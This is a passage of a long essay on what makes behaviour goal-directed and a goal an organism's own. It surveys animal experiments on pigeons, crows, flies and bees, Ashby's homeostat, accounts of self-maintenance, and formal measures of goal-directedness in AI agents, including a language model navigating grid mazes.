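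In 1984 the American psychologist Robert Epstein and his colleagues reproduced the box problem with pigeons. They trained the birds to push a small box towards a green spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a fixed box and peck a toy banana hanging above it. The birds also learned that flying or jumping at the banana earned nothing. The researchers then hung the banana out of reach and put the box elsewhere. The birds looked back and forth between the two, then pushed the box towards the banana, stopped underneath it, climbed up and pecked. This took about a minute. Pigeons that had learned to climb and peck but not to push did not solve the problem, and those that had learned to push without a target pushed the box around aimlessly.

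Epstein explained the performance by the birds' training. When one learned act stops working, others that have worked before tend to return, and each act changes the scene in a way that can trigger the next. For example, a bird that has pushed a box under a banana is now in the situation where it learned to climb.

The experiment shows that a sudden, correct solution, even after a pause, is not enough to establish insight. But it doesn't show that the pigeons had no plan, since a planner also has to build its plans from what it already knows. Epstein did show that nobody can interpret such a performance without knowing the animal's history. Köhler's chimpanzees, for example, had spent a lot of time playing with boxes and sticks.

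Tolman's work has a similar problem. In a separate experiment, he and Honzik reported insight in rats that, after finding one path blocked, appeared to infer that a second path was blocked too. Santana and Borba (2015), in *Edward Chace Tolman e o uso da aprendizagem latente e do reforçamento*, cite a criticism that the rats' preliminary training had closely resembled the test, and that Tolman omitted this training from his 1932 book's description of the experiment.

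### Crows and hidden tools

New Caledonian crows make and use tools in the wild, and earlier experiments had shown that they can use one tool to get another, but the birds in those experiments could see every part of the problem at once. Gruber and colleagues wanted to exclude two explanations that do not involve planning. In a perceptual-motor feedback loop, an animal keeps doing whatever visibly brings the reward closer, as the string-pulling bumblebees did. In chaining, each completed step has become rewarding and triggers the next.

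Researchers caught 14 wild crows and tested them with a wooden screen that had three large compartments facing in different directions, so a bird could see into only one at a time. Food or tools lay either in a horizontal tube, where a crow could pull them out with a stick, or on a platform that collapsed when a crow dropped a stone onto it.

In the stick problem, one compartment held meat on a platform, another held a stone in a tube, and a third held a stick in a tube. The crow had a minute to look around. The experimenter then put a short stick in a small fourth compartment that had been empty. To get the meat, the crow had to use the short stick to pull the stone out of its tube, then carry the stone to the platform. The experimenter ended the trial if the crow went for the stick in the tube or took the short stick straight to the meat. The stone problem was the reverse, so the crow had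 to use a stone to get a stick, then use the stick to get meat from a tube.

Guessing can't account for the crows' results on the stick problem. A crow passed if it got 16 out of 20 trials right. A crow guessing between two options would do this about 0.6 per cent of the time in a given set of 20 trials, and at some point within 40 trials in a few per cent of cases. Of the 11 crows that started with the stick problem, seven passed within 40 trials and one more in 43. The other three crows started with the stone problem, failed it, and then passed the stick problem in 22 to 24 trials. One crow, Saturn, made no mistakes in 20 trials on the stick problem. Only four of the 14 crows passed the stone problem.

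Learning during the test might account for some of them. In the stick problem, the stone was always the right thing to fetch, so a crow could have learned the rule "go to the stone" from its first few rewards. The stone's position changed from trial to trial, so the crow would have had to remember where it was, but it would not have needed to think about the meat.

The next experiment made such a rule much less useful. Eight crows got stick problems, stone problems and a new "shortcut" problem in mixed order. In the shortcut, the first tool was a stone and the meat was on a platform, so the crow had to go straight to the meat and ignore two useless sticks. Four of the eight passed, the two fastest in 25 and 26 trials, and Saturn was among those that failed. This is the strongest part of the study, because the right use for a stone now depended on where the meat was, which the crow could not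 see when it picked up the stone.

Finally, three of the successful crows had to choose between two pieces of apparatus that contained the same tool. When they started with a stick, they scored 18, 17 and 16 out of 20 straight away. Gruber and colleagues take this as evidence that the birds could plan with information they had never needed before. A simpler possibility is that the birds had learned over months of training that sticks go with tubes. But a similar habit of taking stones to platforms would have solved the stone version, and none of the three passed that version within 20 trials.

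A crow might also plan as it goes along, by carrying a tool to one compartment, looking in and moving on. In 2017 the experimenters allowed this, so they later reanalysed only the trials in which a bird went directly to one apparatus and used its tool there. Two crows still did well on the stick problem, choosing correctly in 12 of 14 and 14 of 18 trials. In 2018 the experimenters counted it as an error if a bird looked into a compartment without acting there.

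Gruber and colleagues call their results conclusive evidence that birds can plan several steps ahead with tools. That seems slightly too strong, given how badly most of the crows did with stones and how much training they needed. On average, a crow made about 31 errors just learning to choose between tools in separate compartments. But because the stages were hidden, the sight of approaching food could not have guided the birds, and chaining does not easily explain the shortcut. At least a few of the birds very likely chose their first move by what it would lead to. Gruber and colleagues leave open whether those birds imagine the whole sequence or only its main decision points.

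### Two inferences that fail

An animal that proceeds by trial and error may also plan. Tolman's rats went from random choices to pauses to settled performance in the same task, and the early trials presumably gave them the information they considered when they later paused. The crows made dozens of errors before they could do anything that looked like planning. Trial and error can itself be part of a plan. The person at the door who tries the keys in order, keeping the failed ones to one side, has a plan for searching but doesn't know which key will work.

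The lack of a plan doesn't show that an animal has no goal. The person with the keys has a goal but no plan. The same may be true of a rat that stops pressing a lever once it dislikes the pellets, since a rat can do that without planning. A cat in a puzzle box for the first time might also have a definite idea of being outside but no idea how to get there.

A better test combines familiar parts in a new arrangement. If an animal has learned what each part does but has never met them together, a correct first attempt can't come from practice with the whole. Researchers need to score first attempts separately, because a total of 16 out of 20 could include a good deal of learning during the test. They also need to test many animals, because with two options about half would be right first time even if all were guessing. Some animals should miss one part of the training, as some of Epstein's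 pigeons did, to show whether success depends on knowing that part.

Another test changes a step in the middle of a route. Suppose an experimenter puts a rat that knows a maze well near the far end, where it finds that an alley it normally uses has been closed. When returned to the start, a rat that relied on stored values would set off along the old route. So would a rat that had stored only where each place usually leads, at least until it had made the trip again. A rat that planned the route before setting off would go another way at the first fork, if it knew of one.

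Thorndike's cats started without any such knowledge of the box, which was part of Morgan's complaint about the experiments. To test for planning, Thorndike would have had to let a cat learn separately that the loop lifts the bolt and that a door opens when its bolt is up, and then record what the cat did the first time he shut it in the box.

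## What would make a goal the animal's own

A cat that passed such a test would have a plan, but a plan can serve somebody else's goal. A car's navigation system works out a route from a map before the car moves, but the driver chooses the destination and so supplies the standard of success. Nobody supplies the cat's standard in this way, so if it has one, it must come from somewhere else.

### Ashby's homeostat

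In 1948 the British psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a trial-and-error machine whose standard anyone could trace. His homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each unit sent the others a current proportional to its magnet's distance from the centre, and these currents pushed the other magnets. With some settings of the connections, the magnets settled in the centre and returned there if someone moved them, while with others a small push made them swing further and further away.

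Each unit also had a switch with 25 positions, which set the direction and strength of a connection. Ashby took the values from a published table of random numbers. If a magnet swung more than about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay moved the switch to its next position and kept moving it until the magnet came back. The four switches together had 390,625 (25⁴) possible combinations.

In one demonstration, Ashby used a single unit and reversed its wiring. The magnet swung away, the switch moved one step, and the new setting happened to work. When he reversed the wiring again, the switch went through three settings that didn't work before the fourth brought the magnet back. If a proportion *p* of the settings is stable and they come in random order, the search takes about 1/*p* steps on average, or about four if one setting in four is stable.

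The machine could also deal with problems that Ashby had not thought of when he built it. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre, so they had to move together. This made the system unstable, and the switches stepped until they reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again. The homeostat keeps whatever setting it had when the magnets came back, much as Guthrie thought a cat keeps its last movement. It has no record of the settings that failed.

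Ashby compared the machine to Jennings's *Stentor*, and to a rat on an electrified grid that jumps, squeals and bites until it happens to press a pedal that stops the shocks. He thought that living things adapt in the same way, changing their learned behaviour until certain "essential variables" return to safe limits. Body temperature is one such variable, because an animal dies if it gets too hot or too cold.

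But Ashby chose the 45-degree limit. If he had set the relay at 30 degrees, the machine would have searched for settings that kept the magnets within 30. A homeostat whose magnet stays at 60 degrees keeps switching settings, but little else happens to it.

Stefano Franchi read the homeostat as a thought experiment about the theory that life is fundamentally heteronomous, meaning that something outside an organism governs what it does. *Ashby's Passive Contingent Machines Are not Alive* accepts this reading but rejects the theory, which it blames for the failure of computational approaches to produce lifelike agents. *For Biological Systems, Maintaining Essential Variables Within Viability Limits Is Not Passive* objects that living systems actively keep themselves within their limits, and that Ashby was studying adaptation, not autonomy. The second point seems the fairest verdict on the homeostat,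 which shows how a system can find a way to meet a standard that existed before the search began.

### Standards from evolutionary history

On one account, natural selection supplies an animal's standards. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping helped earlier hearts to spread. Philosophers call this a selected-effect function. Similarly, hunger exists because animals that looked for food when short of energy left more descendants, so a hungry cat that finds nothing has failed by a standard that selection set long before the cat was born.

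This account explains error well. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has pumping as its function, because its history has not changed. The account can also cover new behaviour. No ancestor of Cat 12 pulled a wire loop, but some philosophers extend selection to processes within a single lifetime, and learning by the law of effect is an obvious candidate. Evolution would then have set the standard for success, such as getting food, and learning would have selected pulling the loop.

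The usual objection comes from a thought experiment that the American philosopher Donald Davidson published in 1987. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles an exact double of a living person. A cat assembled the same way would struggle in a puzzle box and eat the fish, but it would have no evolutionary history, so by this account nothing it did could succeed or fail. Some defenders accept that result, arguing that their theory is about real organisms and no such cat exists.

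Selective breeding seems to me a more awkward case for the theory than swamps, since it actually happens.

Breeders selected pointers for standing still at the scent of game because hunters wanted it. People set the pointer's standard, as Ashby set the homeostat's, yet few would deny that the urge to point now belongs to the dog. A history of selection can therefore explain where a standard came from without settling whose it is. An animal's goal can also differ from what selection favours, which is leaving descendants. A neutered cat, for example, still wants fish although it can no longer breed.

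### Standards from self-maintenance

On a rival account, the standard comes from what an organism must do now to stay in existence. Barandiaran and Rama defend a version of this account in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*. On their view, the heart's function is to pump blood because the liver, the lungs and the rest of the body rely on its pumping to maintain themselves, and the heart relies on them. This mutual dependence also determines how much of an activity the body needs. Someone who has not breathed for two minutes needs to breathe faster than someone who has been breathing normally. Davidson's double would have standards from its first moment, because it would start to die if its heart stopped.

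The homeostat's valves and relays do not make or repair one another, and they would last at least as well unused. Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007), in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour*, define an autonomous system as a set of processes that keep one another going and would run down if separated. They argue that if a designer fixes everything about a system, and the system cannot rebuild itself by its own actions, its goals are the designer's, however adaptable it is.

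*Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) applies a similar idea to Ashby's essential variables. It identifies them by the system's own dynamics rather than by an observer's choice. Among other conditions, the system's actions must affect the variable, and changes in the variable must be able to bring the system closer to ceasing to exist. Energy reserves and tissue condition qualify, but a language model's weights do not, because the model does nothing to avoid or repair damage to them. The angle of Ashby's magnets would not qualify either.

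Barandiaran and Rama argue that behaviour can maintain itself, as a living body does, because performing a habit strengthens whatever produces it. They compare a single habit to a parasite, but think that a network of interdependent habits gives an animal an identity, which it can maintain or lose. In their account, a goal holds part of this network together and usually serves wider goals. They reject the simpler idea that a system's goal is whatever state it tends to end up in, because it would mean that an animal could never fail and that the main goal of every living thing was to die.

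They also set conditions on how a goal-directed action starts, adjusts and ends:

- The goal has to shape the action from its start. Someone who comes across a 50-euro note in the street was not walking there to find it, though they do bend down to pick it up.
- The agent has to be able to correct for disturbances, or to try another route if something blocks the first.
- The ending has to matter to what the agent does next. After a success, the agent moves on to whatever the goal was for, or to something else. After a failure, it tries again with changes, finds another way, or gives up and turns to a different goal.

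The condition on endings excludes the most machines. A robot that halts after finishing a task may only have reached the end of its instructions, and would have halted even if the task had failed. A faulty washing machine that repeats its cycle forever does not count as persistent. The homeostat adjusts very well, but nothing follows when its magnets settle, whereas a cat that gets out of the box goes on to eat.

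Barandiaran and Rama test their conditions on a mistake that infants make between about 8 and 12 months. An adult hides a toy at place A at least three times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it at place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. Barandiaran and Rama think the infant is still looking for the toy, but that its practised reach no longer fits this goal. Infants do better if they sit for the searches at A and stand for the search at B, which suggests that the practised movement at least partly causes the mistake.

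Self-maintenance may be too broad a criterion. *Fungal Memory and Minimal Cognition* (2026) describes the enactivist view, on which even the simplest organisms show basic cognition by keeping their essential variables within limits. A fungus would then have standards of its own. That may be true, but it doesn't distinguish the fungus from a cat trying to get out of a box. Staying alive is also a crude standard, since it doesn't rank fresh fish above stale if a cat can live on either. Defenders reply that organisms respond to how close they are to their limits, not just to crossing them, so some states within the limits can be better than others.

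Goals that shorten an animal's life are harder to explain by self-maintenance. Male antechinuses, which are small Australian marsupials, mate for a few weeks and then die, largely from stress. Their mating looks as much their own as anything they do, but it hardly keeps them in existence. Barandiaran and Rama could say that mating maintains the animal's behavioural identity rather than its body, but that identity ends when the body dies. Natural selection easily explains why the males mate this way.

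### Causal unity and the animats

A goal can hardly be a system's own if there is no single system. In *A Tale of Two Animats*, Albantakis (2017) asked when a set of parts forms a single system. She used animats, simulated creatures in a small grid world where blocks fall from above. An animat can move left or right, and it has to catch blocks one unit wide and avoid blocks three units wide. Its fitness is the number of blocks it correctly catches or avoids.

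Each animat had a network with at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, all either on or off. The networks began with no connections. Fifty populations then evolved for 60,000 generations through random mutation and selection for fitness. Thirteen of them produced animats that never made a mistake. Six of those thirteen had networks with feedback loops, while in the rest signals ran only from sensors to motors.

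Someone watching a perfect animat would naturally say that it is trying to catch small blocks. Albantakis asked whether anything inside it corresponds to that description. One measure of representation is

*R* = *H*(*E* : *M* | *S*),

which is the information that the internal states *M* share with features of the environment *E*, beyond what the sensors *S* supply at that moment. A simple camera scores zero, since it only copies its input. In a similar task, even larger animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits, less than it takes to answer one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. Albantakis also points out that an observer has to choose which features go into *E*, and that a network may contain information without using it.

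Albantakis therefore turned to integrated information theory, which measures how much the parts of a system constrain one another. The measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of that constraint is lost when one cuts the system in the least damaging way. If signals run only one way, some part gets nothing back from the rest, and Φ is zero. In one of the animats with feedback, two hidden elements influenced each other and formed a unit with Φ above zero. Although both this animat and the one-way animat play perfectly, Albantakis concludes that the first contains an entity with borders of its own, while the second is only a cascade of switches.

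If Albantakis is right, we couldn't tell from any record of the animats' successes which of them might have goals of their own. She notes that a one-way network with enough elements and time could in principle do any task. Feedback may still be useful, because it lets a small network do more. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, they evolved more integrated networks.

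Unity doesn't give a system a standard for success, however. If an engineer wired up two switches so that each copied the other's last state, the pair would be integrated, but there would be nothing it could succeed or fail at. The homeostat's units all act on one another too, so it may well score higher on this measure than half of the perfect animats. The experimenters also set the rule about small and large blocks for all the animats, integrated or not. Albantakis does not claim that any of them has a goal of its own. She thinks that would take an enormous number of mechanisms, and that the animats are a long way from it.

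Causal unity is therefore more useful for identifying who has the goal than what the goal is. Self-maintenance better explains why a result matters to the animal, and evolutionary history explains why animals have the standards they do, including some that lead to their deaths. A hungry cat satisfies all three accounts, which is probably why its hunger seems so clearly its own.

### Action without a prompt

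An animal that acts when nothing has prompted it might seem to be following goals of its own. Brembs's *The Importance of Being Active* describes experiments with a tethered fruit fly inside an evenly lit drum with blank walls. What the fly sees stays the same, but its attempts to turn drift slowly from side to side over half an hour, with sudden spikes that match the quick turns of a fly in free flight. In 2007 Maye and colleagues analysed the pattern mathematically and concluded that the fly actively generates it, and that it is not just noise in a system that responds to input.

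This is good evidence that a fly does more than react, but its turns need not have a purpose. Frith (2013), in *The psychology of volition*, explains that being unpredictable can be useful in itself. Many fish bend away from a sudden pressure change on one side of the body. The tentacled snake triggers this reflex with one part of its body, and the fish jumps into its mouth. A cockroach is harder to catch because nobody can predict exactly which way it will run from a puff of air. Evolution can favour a source of random variation without giving the animal a goal for each movement.

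Predictable behaviour can also serve an animal's own goals, as when a hungry cat goes towards the smell of fish. Barandiaran and Rama therefore do not require the cause of an action to lie inside the animal.

How the fly uses its variation is more revealing. Brembs describes mutant flies whose optic lobes, which process vision, are only about 12 per cent of their normal volume. These flies can detect motion but not its direction, yet they fly straight by trying turns until the scene stops moving. Normal flies avoid headings at which the experimenter adds visual motion that they cannot control. Brembs concludes that flies find control rewarding in itself, though they may just dislike the motion. If Brembs is right, flies have a standard that no experimenter gave them.

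### Trade-offs between needs

An animal often has to give up some of one thing to get another, while a thermostat has only one thing to regulate. In 2009 Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were more likely to leave if the shell was of a kind they liked less. In 2022 Matilda Gibbons and colleagues let bumblebees choose between feeders, some of them unpleasantly hot. The bees avoided the hot feeders when all the feeders held equally sweet sugar water, but used them more when the cool ones held a weaker solution.

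A fixed reflex to shock or heat would not vary in this way. Heat and sugar must both affect a single choice, which is some evidence that the needs belong to one system. The bees had also learned which colours marked the hot and the sweet feeders, so they could weigh heat against sugar before touching either feeder.

But a very simple process can produce a trade-off. In 1974 Julius Adler and Wung-Wai Tso exposed *E. coli* to an attractive and a repellent chemical at the same time, and the bacteria moved according to whichever had the stronger effect. A trade-off is better evidence when it depends on the animal's current needs and on remembered outcomes, and when it affects actions the animal has learned.

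### Acquiring new goals

Animals sometimes pursue things that seem to have little to do with their original needs. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (Chittka, Skeels and colleagues, 2025) discusses bumblebees that rolled small balls near their nest without getting any sugar for it. The bees went out of their way to return to the balls and rolled them more over time, whereas bees soon give up on an empty flower. Younger bees rolled the balls more than older ones did, and play in many vertebrates follows the same pattern. Chittka and colleagues think that the bees enjoy it. Ball rolling does seem to be rewarding, but it may have evolved to be rewarding because it trains young bees to handle flowers.

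A new goal may always depend on older standards in some way. Rolf and Asada (2014), in *Where do goals come from?*, argue that a learner acquires goals by summarizing rewards it already has. They write the reward for taking an action *a* in a situation *c* as

*r*(*c*, *a*) = −‖*h*(*c*) − *f*(*a*)‖² + *e*₁(*c*) + *e*₂(*a*).

Here *h*(*c*) is the goal that the situation calls for, *f*(*a*) is the outcome of the action, and the reward falls as the distance between them grows. The last two terms cover effects that depend only on the situation or only on the action. In one of the paper's experiments, a learner received rewards based only on how eye-catching things were. It came to pick out its own hand and to treat objects as things to reach for.

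Rolf and Asada also prove that one can rewrite any reward function in this form. That makes the method very general, but if every reward function contains a hidden goal in this sense, finding one does not show much about whether the system has a real goal.

Choosing between targets does not make a goal the animal's own either. Di Paolo and Iizuka described a simulated agent that moved from side to side under falling shapes. It had evolved to catch circles when an outside signal was off and diamonds when the signal was on, and the best agents succeeded more than 85 per cent of the time. They then replaced the outside signal with a small circuit inside the agent, whose output depended on both its own rhythm and what the agent sensed. The agent now sometimes caught circles and sometimes avoided them, and might have seemed capricious to an observer. But Di Paolo and Iizuka deny that it was autonomous,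 because the circuit could just as well have controlled the agent remotely from another room.

One could also describe the parts of a cat's brain that regulate hunger as a control circuit. On Di Paolo and Iizuka's account, the difference is that those parts and the rest of the cat keep each other alive.

People often keep pursuing a goal after the need that led to it is gone. In 1937 the American psychologist Gordon Allport gave the example of a former sailor who first went to sea to earn a living and still longs for the sea after growing rich ashore. Allport called this functional autonomy. Something similar may happen in animals, but it is easy to confuse with habit, because a rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it no longer likes is also acting without its original reason. Blocking the usual action could help tell the two apart, because an animal with a new goal should look for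 another way to reach it, while an animal with only a habit has no particular reason to.

### Learning as a marker of feeling

A goal could be an animal's own without the animal feeling anything about it, but several biologists think that some kinds of learning are good evidence of feeling. In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose "unlimited associative learning" as a marker of minimal consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features and new sequences of actions, link events separated in time, build one learned association on another, and change its response when the value of something changes. They find it in most vertebrates and in some insects, octopuses and their relatives.

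Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt, in *The Ancient Origins of Consciousness* (2016), look specifically for feelings of good and bad. One of their main signs is learning a new whole-body action from reward or punishment. They do not count simple reflexes or the simplest kinds of conditioning. Cat 12 would meet their criterion. It is natural to reason that if an animal can learn to repeat almost any act that brings fish, then getting fish must be good for it in a general way, and that pleasure would make it so.

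The severed spinal cords that learned to keep a leg raised show that learning from results does not always need feeling. Chittka and colleagues make a similar point about learned helplessness, the failure to escape avoidable shocks after inescapable ones. Headless cockroaches and rats with severed spinal cords show it too, even though it looks like despair. Chittka and colleagues conclude that basic associative learning is far from enough to show consciousness. Ginsburg and Jablonka could agree, as could Feinberg and Mallatt, because learning to prolong a leg movement is not very flexible learning.

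Experiments on people come closer to Ginsburg and Jablonka's markers. In 2005 Peter Bayley, Jennifer Frascino and Larry Squire studied two men with severe amnesia, who had to learn which object in each of eight pairs was correct. Over many weeks of trial and error, the men learned to choose correctly most of the time, although they could not remember the earlier sessions. When they had to sort all sixteen objects at once, their performance collapsed. They had learned from results without knowing what they had learned, but slowly and inflexibly. That fits Ginsburg and Jablonka's view that flexibility is what matters.

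In 2008 Mathias Pessiglione and colleagues reported that people could learn to choose profitably from symbols that flashed by too quickly to see. But in 2021 Lina Skora and colleagues found no such learning in their experiments, and argued that such learning requires awareness of the symbols. Other work has found that people learn to blink at a tone that comes before a puff of air only if they notice that the puff follows it, at least when there is a gap between the two.

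None of these people lacked feeling altogether. The amnesic men were awake and knew when they had chosen correctly, and Pessiglione's volunteers could see what they had won. They were unaware of a cue or of having learned, but they still experienced the result. These experiments therefore don't refute the proposed markers, and flexible learning is reasonable evidence of feeling when other evidence supports the same conclusion. Chittka and colleagues recommend combining several signs, and note that antidepressants relieve states like helplessness in some intact insects.

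An animal might also feel hunger or pain without having any sense of being the one who acts. Frith describes people with brain damage who cannot move their left arm but insist that they can and do. He suggests that they are aware of intending to move the arm but do not notice that it has stayed still. A sense of agency that can be this wrong is a poor guide to what a person is doing, and animals cannot report theirs.

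### Desire, feeling and moral standing

An individual has moral standing if what happens to it matters morally for its own sake. Many philosophers think this requires feeling. Peter Singer argues that a being that cannot suffer or enjoy anything has no interests. On this view, the homeostat and the severed spinal cord have no standing, however well they regulate themselves, and evidence that an animal has a goal matters only so far as it is also evidence that the animal feels something.

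Others think desires may be enough. Peter Carruthers argued in 1999 that an animal whose desires are frustrated could deserve sympathy even if it had no conscious experiences. Shelly Kagan, in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019), suggests that a being that has preferences and acts on them could have standing even if it cannot feel. If they are right, the results of outcome devaluation tests have some moral importance. A rat that presses less once it dislikes the pellets has probably been acting on a desire, while a rat that presses from habit may have no desire that the experimenter could frustrate.

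Paul Taylor's *Respect for Nature* (1986) extends moral standing much further, to every living organism, including nettles and fungi. Taylor held that each organism pursues its own good in its own way, and that this gives people a reason to respect it whether or not it feels or wants anything. His view is close to the self-maintenance account of goals.

Supporters of the desire view can point out that people's lives seem to go worse when their desires go unfulfilled, even if they never find out. A woman who wants her husband to be faithful does not get what she wants if he cheats and is never caught. But she can feel, and it is much less obvious that an unfulfilled desire would matter in a creature that had never felt anything.

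Thorndike's cats probably have moral standing on all of these views, but the views differ on what was wrong with shutting them in the boxes. If only feelings count, the harm was the cats' hunger and distress. If desires count as well, keeping a cat in when it wanted to get out was a harm in itself, and would have been even if the cat had felt nothing.

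## Testing artificial systems for goals

A machine is in some ways a better subject for these tests than a cat, because an experimenter can copy a trained program exactly, run the copies from the same starting point, check what the training rewarded and read every number inside the program. Researchers still have to decide what would count as a goal, and they have proposed versions of several of the older definitions that are precise enough to calculate.

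### Adapting to different effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change how it acts if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would choose another price if its customers became more careful with money. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe doesn't fit, since it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

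Their main example is an imaginary mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so one time in four the mouse slips to the side it didn't choose. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70, compared with 0.30 if it chooses left. If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese should choose left. If it does so after it has had a chance to find out about the ice, it counts as an agent. Most of Hershberger's chicks, faced with a similar reversal, kept running toward the food.

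The mouse may learn about the ice through repeated trials, so it can pass the test by trial and error. This makes the test more lenient than outcome devaluation, where the rat has to change its behaviour before it learns anything more about what pressing the lever earns. Cat 12 would probably pass, since it would eventually find another way out if the loop stopped working. But Lewis's model cats would also pass, although nothing in them registers success.

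Kenton and colleagues also have a way to distinguish a system's goals from its means. Suppose the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only because of the cheese. The same test would work on the puzzle-box cat. An experimenter could give the cat fish whether or not it got out, and keep changing the fastening. A cat that went on learning each new fastening would seem to have escape as a goal in itself.

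A thermostat fails the test because it would still turn the heater on in the cold if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewired heater, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They treat most programs trained by reward the same way. Such a program's rule for choosing actions is fixed once training ends, so only the training process would have adapted the rule to a different world. The matchbox machine likewise adapts only while its operator is there to move the beads. Language models are less clear-cut, because a model with fixed weights (the numbers that training sets) can still read the results of its earlier actions and act differently.

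### Predicting behaviour from a goal

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) start instead from Dennett's view that people may attribute a goal to a system when this helps them predict its behaviour. They treat behaviour as goal-directed to the extent that one can predict it well by assuming that the system optimises a given utility function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is.

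In an example from MacDermott and colleagues, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse observes where the cheese is and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. Because a real agent may pursue a goal imperfectly, they consider every level of success the mouse could have. For each level, they take the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so that the prediction assumes nothing except the goal. The best of these predictions is that the mouse will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8.

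They score a prediction by the average natural logarithm of the probability it gave to what the mouse did:

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.

Someone who ignored the goal would give each direction a probability of 0.5 and score ln 0.5, or −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference between the two scores, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its movements are just as predictable from the cheese's location. MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign if this seems odd.

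Larger tasks allow higher scores. In a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, the researchers widened the goal from one square to four and scored the best possible behaviour each time. The score for reaching the goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9 because more ways of behaving now led to success, which made success weaker evidence that the agent was aiming for the goal. The researchers also used a program to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The score for that function stayed above 32 because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal described its behaviour better.

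MacDermott and colleagues' score is a good measure of evidence for a goal, but it can't distinguish a goal from a habit unless someone devalues the outcome. A marble in a bowl also gets a high score. If we treat its direction as a choice, a marble that starts to the left or right of the bottom and always rolls towards it scores 0.69. Kenton and colleagues' test excludes the marble because it would still roll downhill if someone turned the bowl upside down, even though this would take it away from the centre. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score applies only to the circumstances in which the behaviour occurred, and suggest also calculating it after interventions.

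### The missing cheese and other objections

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If a mouse is in a grid with no cheese, every way of moving does equally well, so a mouse looking for cheese is indistinguishable from one wandering about. They conclude that, without some qualification, the definition makes any system goal-directed towards anything it can't influence.

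MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that the score is 0 when a system's choices cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard answer that 0 is then also the highest score any behaviour could get, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed. This is true but a weak objection, because a score of 0 just means that the system's behaviour can be predicted no better by assuming the goal than by guessing. The same is true of their examples of a stone that cannot move and a mouse that ends up in a black hole whichever way it goes.

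The missing cheese brings back an older problem, though, because the mouse may really be searching, like the cat at the empty mousehole, and a score of 0 wouldn't reflect that. MacDermott and colleagues can say, as they do about low scores in general, that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't mean there is no goal. An experimenter could also test the mouse in grids that sometimes contain cheese.

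Choosing between finer and coarser goals is harder. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that one can keep adding conditions to a goal, and that it is very hard to say in general which version the mouse is pursuing. A theorem by MacDermott and colleagues adds to the difficulty. If a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier outcome is always at least as high as its score for the later one. A cat that can reach the fish only by leaving the box would therefore never score higher for getting fish than for getting out, even if it cared only about fish.

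Experiments can settle many of these questions one at a time. The experimenter can swap the cheese for another kind, feed the mouse first, or, as Kenton and colleagues propose, break the link between the two outcomes. Some distinctions will always remain untested, but that is true of people's goals as well.

Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a score describes only the fit between a system and the model somebody chose for it. The choice does matter, as MacDermott and colleagues also say. But once the model is stated, the score is not a matter of opinion, just as an object's speed is not a matter of opinion once the frame of reference is stated. Rajcic and Søgaard's complaint about systems that respond to one another is more practical. If two mice race for the cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do, and the calculation quickly becomes too long to carry out.

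Looking inside the system may not avoid these problems. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) gave copies of a language model further training, scoring some copies on every word or word fragment and others on a single random one. They then trained a classifier that could tell the two kinds apart from the models' activations, the values they compute while processing text. They treat reward that comes in only a few places as a mark of goal-directedness, since earning it should require looking further ahead. But the classifier may have recognised the style of training rather than goal-directedness.

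Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and found that another program could not identify the task from a network's weights. Their conclusion that systems do not encode goals directly seems too strong, because sorting points into two groups is hardly a goal, and Xu and Rivera had looked at activity instead of weights. A better objection is that a mouse might find cheese by looking for something yellow, and then no internal state would represent cheese.

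### A language model in a maze

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined both approaches in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available language model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares, and from open floors to dense mazes. Because the model could see the whole map, it had no need to explore, so the experiment tested goal-following rather than trial and error.

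On the test grids, the model made a best possible move every time on open floors and about two-thirds of the time in the densest mazes. Arghal and colleagues also reflected or rotated the grids, flipped them along a diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, which suggests that the model was not relying on, say, a preference for moving right.

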